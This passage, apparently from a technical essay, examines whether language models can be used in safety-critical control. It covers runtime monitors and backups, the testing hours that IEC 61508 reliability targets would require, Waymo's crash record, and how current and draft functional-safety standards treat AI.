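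When a separate monitor raises an alarm, the system does not need a response from a large language model. The software compares embeddings of nearby objects with the stored dangers and plans a path that avoids any close match. On a real drone, finding landing places before the alarm took 5.8 seconds, and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and the path planning 1.3 seconds. That may be fast enough for a hovering drone, but the car in the motorway example would have left its lane by then.

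In more than 90% of simulated cases, FORTRESS found a safe plan for landing a drone on a roof. In the rest, every roof had something dangerous on it. One comparison method avoided all objects and often found no plan. Another ignored what the objects were and sent the drone towards rooftop parties and fire engines.

The method's main weakness is in recognising danger. Ganai and colleagues tested it on written descriptions for boats and cars, and on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The table shows balanced accuracy with three embedding models.

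| Embedding model | Boats | Cars | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen2 | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 81% | 90% | 66% |

A different model did best in each setting, and a designer would need dangerous examples to test which one to use. Even the best one for the robot missed 18% of the dangerous scenes. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked directly about each scene, missed none. But it wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones and took 2.7 seconds per answer in a timing test, which is why Ganai and colleagues wanted to avoid asking a model during an emergency.

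The stored landing places can also become out of date, and some may be wrong from the start because the vision-language model sometimes marked spots near people or cars. FORTRESS rechecks the surroundings as it approaches and can change its destination, but the recheck relies on the same kind of recognition. The system keeps a fixed distance from each danger, whatever the wind or ground conditions. Ganai and colleagues did not design it for a robot that is already failing.

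Zheng and colleagues found the same gap in research on automated vehicles, where researchers often have formal guarantees against physical hazards such as collisions but rely on tests for unfamiliar scenes and dangers that depend on meaning. AESOP and FORTRESS can guarantee parts of the route to a fallback, but the destination's safety still depends on what a learned model recognised.

### Can the backup cope?

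Designers often add a language model to handle situations that simpler software cannot. If the model fails in one of those situations, the simpler software has to take over in the conditions it handles worst. For example, a conventional controller might keep a car in its lane past a burning vehicle, which the model was supposed to prevent.

The usual argument for a backup is that it does not have to finish the job. It can stop a car before a dangerous stretch of road even if it does not understand the danger, provided something triggers it in time. This argument works well for a reactor, where the backup closes the valves whatever went wrong. It is weaker for a car in a construction zone or a drone over a crowd, because stopping or landing there may require the understanding that has just failed.

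Designers can also keep the model out of situations that the backup could not handle. For example, a car could stay out of a long tunnel with no shoulder unless its simple controller can drive through alone. This protects the safety argument but gives up some of the model's benefit. A more capable backup would restore some of that benefit, but every added ability makes the backup harder to verify, and using a second language model as the backup would remove most of the reason for having one.

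A system that stays safe from one second to the next can still get into trouble later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime filters check for collisions and similar immediate dangers, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A drone could avoid every obstacle and still fly too far to return on its remaining battery. If the designers anticipate this problem, they can add battery charge to the recoverable set, so that the backup takes over while a landing site is within reach.

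### Repeated switching

Switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose each switch doubles the equipment's deviation from its target, because the new controller starts from unsuitable settings, and the deviation then shrinks by 40% each second. If the system switches every second, the deviation is multiplied by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per switch and is about six times as large after ten switches. If it switches every three seconds, the deviation is multiplied by about 0.43 per switch and shrinks toward zero.

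Simplex can cause this kind of alternation. In the queue example, the backup takes over at a gap of 113 metres and slows the car until it is just recoverable again. If the monitor then returns control immediately, the model may accelerate and trigger another switch. Engineers prevent this by requiring a larger margin for the return than for the takeover, and by making each controller stay in charge for a minimum time. This minimum should apply only to the return, because it must never delay a switch to the backup. A cautious design returns control to the model only after the vehicle has stopped and someone has examined the fault.

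Avoiding unnecessary switches to the safe controller also helps. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends the complex one limited information to help it cause fewer fallbacks. The information does not flow the other way, so a faulty model cannot mislead the safe controller by this route.

For language models, these remedies are supported more by general control theory than by proofs for actual systems. Du and Chan treat a model that changes a controller's settings as part of a switched system. They call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

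### When the switch fails

A perfect backup is useless if nothing activates it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one such command in 100, and the backup fails one time in 10,000. Dangerous failures then occur at a rate of

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.00001 per hour, or about once in 100,000 hours.

Making the backup ten times more reliable changes this rate by less than 1%, while making the monitor ten times more reliable reduces it to about once in 900,000 hours. The switch therefore deserves the most engineering effort, and ASTM's rule that assurance components must meet the full assurance level follows the same logic.

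Supporters of Simplex reply that a switch can be much simpler than a language model. Comparing a gap with a stopping distance takes a few lines of code, which engineers can test exhaustively or prove correct. Standards also have rules for applying the strictest requirements to some parts of a system and weaker ones to others.

But those few lines depend on an accurate measurement of the gap. If the car measures it with the same camera software that feeds the model, and that software does not recognise the queue, the monitor calculates a large margin and lets the car accelerate into the queue, even though the monitor's code is correct. A separate radar would make the measurement more independent, though it too can miss a stationary vehicle or mistake a bridge for one. A single independent gauge can be enough for a pressure vessel, but a monitor in traffic may need nearly as much perception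 as the controller it supervises, and it is then no longer a simple component that is easy to verify.

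## How low must the failure rate be, and can testing show it?

Designers have to show that a safety function fails rarely enough. If the function acts only in emergencies, a few hundred or a few thousand tests can be enough. For a language model that controls equipment every second, the same kind of test would take thousands of years on one machine, and it would have to start again with each new version of the model.

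### The target rates

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets separate targets for functions that act rarely and functions that act often. The reactor's pressure trip may act once a year or less, so its target is a probability of failing on each demand. Steering acts continuously, so its target is a number of dangerous failures per hour. In a draft of the standard's first part, IEC (1997) gave these ranges:

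| Level | Rare demands: failures per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Years of running per failure, at the hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 110 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 110 to 1,100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,100 to 11,000 |
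| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,000 to 110,000 |

The second edition of 2010 kept these ranges. The lowest failure rate in the SIL 4 range is also the lowest that anyone may claim for a single system, because the IEC considered it the limit of what complex electronics could achieve.

The targets apply to a whole safety function, such as a pressure sensor, its logic and a valve. But IEC accepts that engineers can calculate only whether the hardware meets them. Engineers have to judge the precautions taken against systematic failures, which include all software faults, so the standard assesses software mainly by how its developers built it. A language model's measured failure rate doesn't show how it was built, so a low rate is not enough by itself to qualify the model for a SIL.

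### Three divided by the rate

Suppose software fails dangerously at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without a dangerous failure is

exp(−*r* × *t*).

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, engineers need a test so long that software failing at rate *r* would pass it only 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives *r* × *t* = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. The test must therefore last

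*t* = 3 / *r* hours

without a single dangerous failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

For a target of one failure in ten million hours, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, this means 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years on one unit. An annex to part 7 of the standard, IEC (2000), uses the same rule and requires enough evidence for the strict end of each range:

| Level | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | Time on one unit |
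|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A model that makes one decision a second makes 36 billion decisions in ten million hours, and the target allows only about one of them to be a dangerous error. Hallucination tests, by contrast, report error rates in whole percentages. The imaginary model from the section on monitors made one wrong decision in 10,000, or 0.36 an hour. Even if only one wrong decision in 1,000 were dangerous and a monitor caught 99% of the dangerous ones, dangerous errors would get through 36 times as often as the target allows.

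Software that meets the target can also fail the test. If the true rate is half the target, the software has only a 22% chance of running for 3/*r* hours without a failure. At a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need a model far better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If one failure occurs, they can keep testing without changing anything, but they then need about 47 million hours instead of 30 million.

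The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use and that someone notices every failure. The second assumption is a problem for language models, whose wrong answers often look right. If testers notice only half the dangerous errors, they need twice as many hours of testing.

### The arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that software has a very low failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

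Fixing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on how the failure rates of six experimental programs fell as programmers removed faults. For one program, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a low enough rate, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that the faults causing frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. After 40 failures in a command and control system, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and this rose to 70 times after 130 failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

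A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers can regain confidence in repaired software only by running it for a long time without failure. Retraining a language model changes far more than a typical repair to a conventional program, because it can alter answers unrelated to the original error.

Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof that the programs fail independently would calculate about 3 joint failures in 10 billion hours, a rate over 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove independence but cannot establish it at such low rates. The shared errors of language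 models, described in the previous section, are frequent enough to show up in ordinary tests.

These arguments concern ordinary software with extremely low failure-rate targets, but the calculation does not depend on how the software works. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop also accepts that testing cannot in practice show a low enough failure rate for systems such as avionics.

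### Slow systems are easier to test

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly on each one, because engineers can compress many years of operation into a short test. Their flight system received ten inputs a second. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

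Some uses of language models are this slow. Suppose a model sets the reactor's temperature target once an hour. Showing that it chooses a dangerous setting at most once in ten million hours then requires 30 million correct test decisions. At three seconds per decision, 100 copies of the model could make them in about ten days.

Finding 30 million realistic cases and judging the answers is harder. One reactor produces fewer than 9,000 hourly cases a year, so engineers would have to invent nearly all of them. A person who spent a minute on each answer would need roughly 280 working years to judge them all. Software could judge them much faster if a simple rule separated safe settings from dangerous ones. But engineers could then install that rule as a limit on the real reactor, where it would block dangerous settings whatever the model's error rate.

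### Gathering hours with a fleet

A fleet gathers hours in parallel, so 10,000 machines running around the clock collect 30 million hours in 125 days. A fleet also exposes a bad model quickly. If the true rate is one failure in 100,000 hours, the first failure in this fleet comes after ten hours on average. Operators can limit the danger by starting with a few machines, or by running the model without connecting it to the actuators. Hours from a disconnected model are weaker evidence, however, because its commands never change the conditions it responds to.

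IEC allows engineers to add up hours from several sites only if the software version is identical, the pattern of use is similar, and failures are reliably reported and documented. Frequent updates make the first condition hard to meet. If a supplier replaced its model every 60 days, nearly 21,000 machines would have to run around the clock to collect 30 million hours on one version, and they would finish only on the day it was retired.

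Running machines in parallel also provides little evidence about events that affect all of them at once, such as the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan. The test of 10,000 machines would have covered only 125 days, and so only the supplier outages, storms and power cuts that occurred in that time. An event that disables the whole fleet once a year on average has a 71% chance of not happening in 125 days.

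### Simulation

Simulated driving costs little and injures nobody. Developers can also repeat the same simulation after every update, which they can't do with real miles. But if they keep adjusting the model until it passes the same cases, a good result no longer shows how it will handle new ones.

A simulator also contains only the situations its designers thought of. Suppose it leaves out a type of situation that occurs once in a million hours, and the model handles one in five such cases dangerously. The model then fails once in five million hours from this cause alone, twice as often as the target allows, and no amount of simulated driving would reveal it. The National Academies warn that performance can also change when a model trained on simulated data is used in the real world. They add that learning methods tend to improve performance in common cases by allowing more errors in rare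 ones, so a good average can hide poor performance in emergencies.

### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about the software before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them combine what they already believe with the test results. For a simple program, this can greatly reduce the hours of testing required.

Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a program has no dangerous fault at all, and allow a 1% chance that it fails at some unknown rate *λ*. After *t* hours without a failure, their average estimate of the failure rate is about

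0.01 × *λ* × exp(−*λ* × *t*).

The least favourable value of *λ* is 1/*t*, which gives an estimate of about 0.0037/*t*. Engineers need 37,000 hours, or about four years on one unit, to bring that estimate down to one failure in ten million hours. If they began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, they would need ten million hours to reach the same average estimate.

Most of the confidence comes from the engineers' initial 99% certainty that the program has no dangerous fault, so they need good reasons for it. If they are only 50% sure, the requirement rises to 2.8 million hours. Proofs and exhaustive tests might justify 99% for a few lines of code that compare a gap with a stopping distance, but not for a language model, which makes errors in nearly every test that researchers give it.

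Expert analysis can also be wrong. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities have often proved wrong, and stressed that dishonesty was not the cause. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining different kinds of evidence helps but does not solve the problem.

Engineers could count experience with an old model as prior evidence for its successor. If they counted each old hour as a tenth of a new one, 30 million old hours would stand in for 3 million new ones, and they would still need 27 million. Nobody has established the right fraction for language models, and it could be close to zero after a major change.

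### Credit for use in service

Years of successful use in other products can count as evidence that software is reliable. The IEC annex on this kind of evidence is mainly for existing components such as operating systems and compilers. It gives the example of software built to SIL 1 that might be shown to achieve SIL 2 after enough successful use.

A popular language model has also been used heavily, but mostly to write emails, answer questions and produce code. These uses are too different from controlling a reactor to meet IEC's condition on similar use. Users also have no dependable way to report every wrong answer, and many never notice the errors.

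### What a change of model does to the evidence

Changing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, creates a new software version, so the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. Changing the prompt can matter just as much. In air traffic control tests by Chang and colleagues, prompt changes improved some results and worsened others. If the prompt includes passages from a manual, even a routine revision of the manual changes the model's input.

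Moving the same weights to another host can have a similar effect. Evidence about the monitor and backup remains valid after all these changes, as long as their safety does not depend on how often the model makes mistakes.

Engineers can compare an old and a new version by giving both the same recorded inputs. If the two versions make the same decision in all of 100 million representative cases, engineers can be 95% confident that the versions differ in fewer than 3 in 100 million. At one decision a second, that still allows a difference about once every 9,000 hours. To limit new dangerous errors to one in ten million hours in this way, engineers would need 108 billion recorded decisions.

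A manufacturer can keep its evidence valid by freezing the model, the prompt and the software that runs them, but the world keeps changing. The National Academies conclude that systems in open surroundings, such as roads, need regular retraining to cope with new objects and situations. Yet the introduction to ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, says that continuous improvement moves a model away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

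### What Waymo's record can establish

Waymo has the largest public record for a driverless system that relies heavily on machine learning. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
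|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figure for serious injuries rests on only about three Waymo crashes, but it is still consistent with a true reduction of at least about 85%.

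The data come from Waymo, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin, the rate of the second kind of crash was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

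This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, but it does not show that they meet a target of one dangerous failure in ten million hours. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 18 million hours. Even a perfect record of that length would only support a claim of one failure in about six million hours. The actual record includes about one injury crash per 100,000 hours, though other road users caused some of these crashes.

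Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in crashes that kill about three people over this distance. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

The figures also combine many software releases. Over ten million miles, a new release would have about 7 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, and a release twice as dangerous would have about 13. Chance alone can shift such counts by several crashes, so the two would be hard to tell apart. Waymo therefore does not use this record to approve new software. It assesses each release before deployment in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process works.

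Crash statistics omit some failures, such as the 13 events in spring 2026 in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes without causing a collision. The human comparison also excludes freeways, and the cities in the data have little snow. IIHS warns that the US reporting system is not yet good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, partly because companies do not have to report their mileage.

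### Giving the model an easier target

Designers need less evidence if an independent safety function protects against the model's errors. The IEC lets them exempt an ordinary control system from the safety requirements if they claim a dangerous failure rate no lower than one in 100,000 hours. They must support the claim with data, identify the foreseeable dangerous failures, and keep the control system separate from the protection.

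Suppose the reactor is allowed at most one accident in ten million hours. If its control system, including the language model, fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the independent pressure trip can fail at most once in 100 demands. Engineers can support the control system's rate with 300,000 failure-free hours, which would take 100 similar reactors about four months, and the trip's rate with 300 successful tests. Without the trip, the control system would need 30 million failure-free hours.

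Designers who update the model often have reason to assume an even higher failure rate for it. If they assume one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, each new version needs only 30,000 failure-free hours of testing. The pressure trip must then fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which is a SIL 3 target. Splitting the target this way works only if the trip acts in time and does not share a cause of failure with the control system. A car has no equally simple trip, so its monitor and backup are much harder to test to the stricter target.

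## Can IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 certify a language model?

Neither standard currently offers a way to certify a general-purpose language model as part of a safety function. Assessors can certify equipment that contains one, provided the equipment stays safe whatever the model does. Committees are now writing standards for the harder cases in between, such as a small model that a manufacturer trains for a single task.

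Certification here means that an independent company checks a product and its development process against a standard. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified ABB's safety controller this way. The CASS Scheme Association's *CASS-508-SW* (2023), a guide for software assessors, has 46 points to check, including 18 on design and development, 7 on verification, and 4 on the specification of safety requirements. Good test results alone would satisfy only a small part of the list.

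### What the standards ask of software

Lundteigen follows one requirement through the process. Developers first write down that the software must shut a reactor down at high pressure, and how fast, for example within 500 milliseconds. In the next documents, they name the pressure sensor, the controller that runs the logic and the valve that closes. Programmers then write the code, and testers work up from single modules to the whole system, checking each level against its own document. Engineers call this the V-model. For traceability, they also record links between the levels, so that anyone can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a piece of code to the requirement behind it.

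IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists techniques and rates them for each SIL. Developers must justify leaving out a "highly recommended" technique or using one that is "not recommended". The highly recommended techniques include certified tools and strongly typed programming languages. Manufacturers add their own restrictions. For example, safety programs written in one of the languages for ABB's controller must not contain loops.

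ISO 26262 has similar tables for ASILs. Both standards also call for structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. At SIL 4 and ASIL D, they highly recommend tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This is easy for a pressure trip that shuts down a reactor when at least two of three sensors report high pressure. The three yes-or-no signals can combine in only eight ways, so engineers can test them all.

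### Which of these demands can a language model meet?

A language model consists of weights and ordinary software that does calculations with them. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) treats the two separately. The code libraries and the compiled program on the chip can follow IEC 61508-3 like other software, but most of the difficulties are in the weights.

| Demand | Can a language model meet it? | Reason |
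|---|---|---|
| Explicit specification | Not if it is general-purpose | Training data takes the place of written requirements |
| Traceability | Only for the model as a whole | Engineers cannot assign particular weights to a requirement |
| Review | Only for the software that runs it | Reviewers cannot read behaviour from billions of numbers |
| Structural coverage | In name only | Almost any input runs nearly all the code |
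| Functional testing | Yes, for the cases tested | Other inputs may give different results |
| Limited response time | Yes, with an external timer | The timer starts the fallback if the answer is late |
| Control of versions | Yes, if the manufacturer keeps its own copy | A supplier can change a hosted model |
| Predictable behaviour | Only for inputs already tested | A frozen model can repeat its answers, but engineers cannot infer new ones |

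A pressure trip can be specified in one sentence. A neural network that must detect every pedestrian in camera images is much harder to specify, because someone has to define what counts as a pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. Its developers at least choose training images for that task. Developers train a general-purpose language model to predict the next token in text from a large part of the web, and neither the data nor the training objective specifies how to run a reactor.

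Traceability is also lost because developers cannot separate the model's behaviours. Conventional software usually has a separate safeguard for each hazard, which engineers can test on its own. Training a network on new examples to address one hazard can weaken its response to another. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists this among the main verification problems.

Code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network, but engineers learn little from it. The program has few branches, so a single prompt can run almost every line. There are still far too many possible inputs to test. The vote among three pressure sensors had eight possible inputs, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

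An annex to the technical report goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3 and marks most of them as applicable to AI, but it covers only the parts of an AI system that existing standards can already handle. According to the annex, formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that software meets its specification, is hardly possible for a whole AI application.

### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

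Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3:2010 rates techniques for software architecture, and its fifth item is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The title refers to AI that corrects faults, not to every use of AI in a safety function, although engineers sometimes summarise IEC 61508 as a ban on AI because of this item.

The rating also does not ban the technique. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at higher levels. Developers could therefore still use it if they justified the choice. Part 7 of the standard suggests that AI could efficiently support supervisory actions in a system with diverse channels.

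Lundteigen nevertheless concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. This goes further than the entry, but it is based on the rest of the standard, which requires developers to achieve a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. All four are difficult with a trained model. The committee is reviewing the entry for future editions, but deleting it would not make a language model easier to certify, because these requirements would remain.

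### Classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024 to help developers use AI in safety-related systems. It contains guidance and no requirements, so an assessor cannot certify a product against it. Its scheme sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can apply existing functional safety standards in full.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
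- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and engineers know of no additional methods that would be.

The scheme also has usage levels, which describe how the AI relates to the safety function. The examples in this table apply them to language models.

| Level | Use of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can decide automatically | A model decides when a robot must stop |
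| A2 | In the safety-related system, where it cannot decide automatically | A model explains faults in the pressure trip to a technician |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model drafts the code of the pressure trip |
| B2 | Only during development, for a function that cannot | A model drafts the code of a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A model sets the reactor's temperature, and bad targets make the trip act more often |
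| D | Outside the safety function and with no effect on it | A model writes shift reports from a copy of the plant's data |

Combining the two gives the report's main table, shown here in simplified form:

| Level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements for that level | No sufficient methods known in 2024 |
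| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only during development. At level D it may also keep learning while the equipment runs.

The table seems too strict about development tools. If a Class III model drafts the code of a pressure trip, the scheme puts it at B1, for which it identifies no sufficient methods. But engineers can review that code and test all eight votes, as they would with a human programmer's code. The safety argument then depends on their checks, not on the model. The tests would be weaker evidence if the model also wrote them, because the same misunderstanding could appear in both the code and the tests.

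Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that the report treats an AI component as a store of knowledge that other software consults for a prediction. A controller instead sends commands to actuators, and the effects of those commands return through the sensors as its next inputs. Ladkin's examples include NASA experiments in which a neural network adjusted the controls of an F-15 aircraft. Ladkin excludes language models from the argument, but a vision-language-action model that steers a car is in the same kind of loop. The report's published text does acknowledge that its diagram of an AI system omits such loops.

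### Which class fits a language model?

The technical report does not classify language models, but it says deep learning models in general are more likely to belong to Class II or III. It puts a car's camera network in Class II, and that example shows what a developer would have to provide.

The camera network performs one task, so its developers can list what they need to do: specify what a pedestrian looks like, find out whether the network handles scenes that fall between its training examples, and detect when the car is in conditions those examples don't cover. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also describes how they might specify the data, for example by including pictures of several types of road and weather. Two people could label each picture independently, and a third could check a random tenth of the pictures.

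A manufacturer that rents a general-purpose language model cannot do most of this. It did not choose the training data, usually cannot inspect it, and cannot say which parts matter for its equipment. It also has no additional methods to make up for this, because current monitors miss too many errors and tests cannot demonstrate the required failure rates. For a safety function, such a model therefore belongs in Class III today.

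A narrower model could plausibly reach Class II. Suppose a crane manufacturer trains a small model to sort spoken requests into "stop", "raise", "lower" and "unclear". Much as with the camera network, the manufacturer can specify the accents, background noise and wording the model must handle, collect matching recordings, and freeze the trained model. The manufacturer would still have to show that its methods reduce the risk far enough, and a plain stop button might serve the same purpose with less effort.

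The class therefore depends on the application and the state of the art as well as the type of network. The report's assessment of Class III is as of its publication date. A new method for verifying large models could move some of them into Class II without any change to the models.

### Why level D is open to any model

At level D, the model cannot affect the safety function, so the safety argument does not need to explain how the model works. The scheme therefore accepts all three classes at this level. Developers must instead prove that the model is separated from the safety function. The report mentions a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, and a hypervisor, which keeps programs apart on the same computer.

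The model can affect safety indirectly. In the reactor, a bad temperature target can raise the pressure until the trip has to act. If this happens once a year, as the designers expected, and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, an accident would occur about once in 1,000 years. If the model's bad targets make the trip act once a month, an accident would occur about once in 83 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before. The report gives a change in this demand rate as its example of level C, where there are no accepted methods for a Class III model.

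The designers can move the model towards level D by limiting its targets. If they keep every target within 3 °C of the recipe and show that no sequence of targets in this range can bring the pressure near its limit, the model can no longer add to the demands on the trip. The limiter then has to meet the safety standard.

A driving model can hardly reach level D, because even if a separate system can brake the car, that system has to act whenever the model outputs a bad path. The safety argument also can't rely on a level D model to improve safety, even if an operator finds its warnings useful.

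### The third edition of IEC 61508

According to IEC, Part 4 of the next edition of IEC 61508 will define the classes as "software technology classes" I, II and III. A draft of Part 1, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope does not include class III software, so a general-purpose language model in a safety function would remain outside it.

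Under a note in the same draft, developers may apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for running language models. This could cause confusion, because the rating would cover the computer and would not show that the model's answers are safe.

The draft of Part 3, which covers software, is less clear. BSI gives a scope item that applies the standard to class I and then names classes II and III after a semicolon, without stating what applies to them. A reader could take this to include class III, which would contradict Part 1, but it looks more like an editing mistake.

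Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026. In mid-November, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still listed Part 1 as in development. IEC's summary of the changes mentions a "clarification" of the scope on artificial intelligence but does not give its wording, so the limits in the published standard could differ from the draft. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition applies until then.

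Two other changes concern software that developers did not write for the job:

- **Existing software.** IEC lists new requirements in Part 3 that absorb an earlier specification on reusing existing software and extend it to the strictest levels. This could help a manufacturer that buys an operating system. It would not help one that rents a class III model, if the draft scope stands.
- **Evidence from use.** IEC has also revised the annex in Part 7 on software with a record of successful use, adding explanations and examples. In 2022, a message to a safety engineering mailing list, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, described near-universal agreement that the old annex was inadequate, but much disagreement about what to add.

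Developers of class II software will need TS 22440. As a technical specification, it can set requirements, unlike TR 5469. According to BSI, the series covers all types of AI and gives specific details on machine learning. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO. IEC lists the same project under the committee responsible for IEC 61508, so the two documents should at least be compatible. If the third edition appears before the series is complete, class II developers will have to wait for the remaining parts.

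### Standards for cars

Three documents cover different ways a car's software can cause harm. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a computer crash or code that differs from its specification. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera system that low sun can blind. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI system errors.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then change the design or restrict where the car may drive. These conditions include sun, fog and dirt for a camera. A language model adds the wording of requests, since two requests with the same meaning can lead to different actions. Feakins and colleagues also place slow answers under this standard, because a model can take three seconds to make a steering decision without having a fault.

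ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to what a developer of a driving model needs. It explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and has clauses on assurance arguments, data, testing, safety analysis and operation. It also covers retraining and re-approving a model after the car goes on sale. But its detailed section on safety requirements is about supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known right answers. That suits a pedestrian detector better than a language model that learned mainly by predicting text.

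The specification also covers value alignment, meaning that the system behaves in line with human values and with what people intend. Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on it and compared the suggested methods with what a car maker can do:

| Suggested method | Who can apply it to a bought-in model? |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing, which deliberately tries to make the model misbehave | The supplier or the car maker |
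| Robustness testing on a well-defined task | The car maker |
| An ethical framework | The car maker, as part of its safety argument |
| Value specification, in practice written instructions to the model | The car maker, but with little evidence that it works in safety-critical use |
| Reward modelling, which trains the model on judgements of its answers | Mostly the supplier, because it takes large resources |

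ISO plans to turn this work into a series of international standards. It registered ISO 8800-1, on definitions and concepts, as a new project on 7 October 2026. The series will address dangerous behaviour caused by AI errors in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. New ISO standards commonly take about three years, so manufacturers will probably use the 2024 specification for some time.

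Shinde and colleagues point out that ISO 26262's ratings assume a driver who can react in time. An attentive driver can lower the required rating from ASIL D to ASIL B. That reduction is not available to a driverless car, so its software has to meet the stricter grade.

### ASIL decomposition

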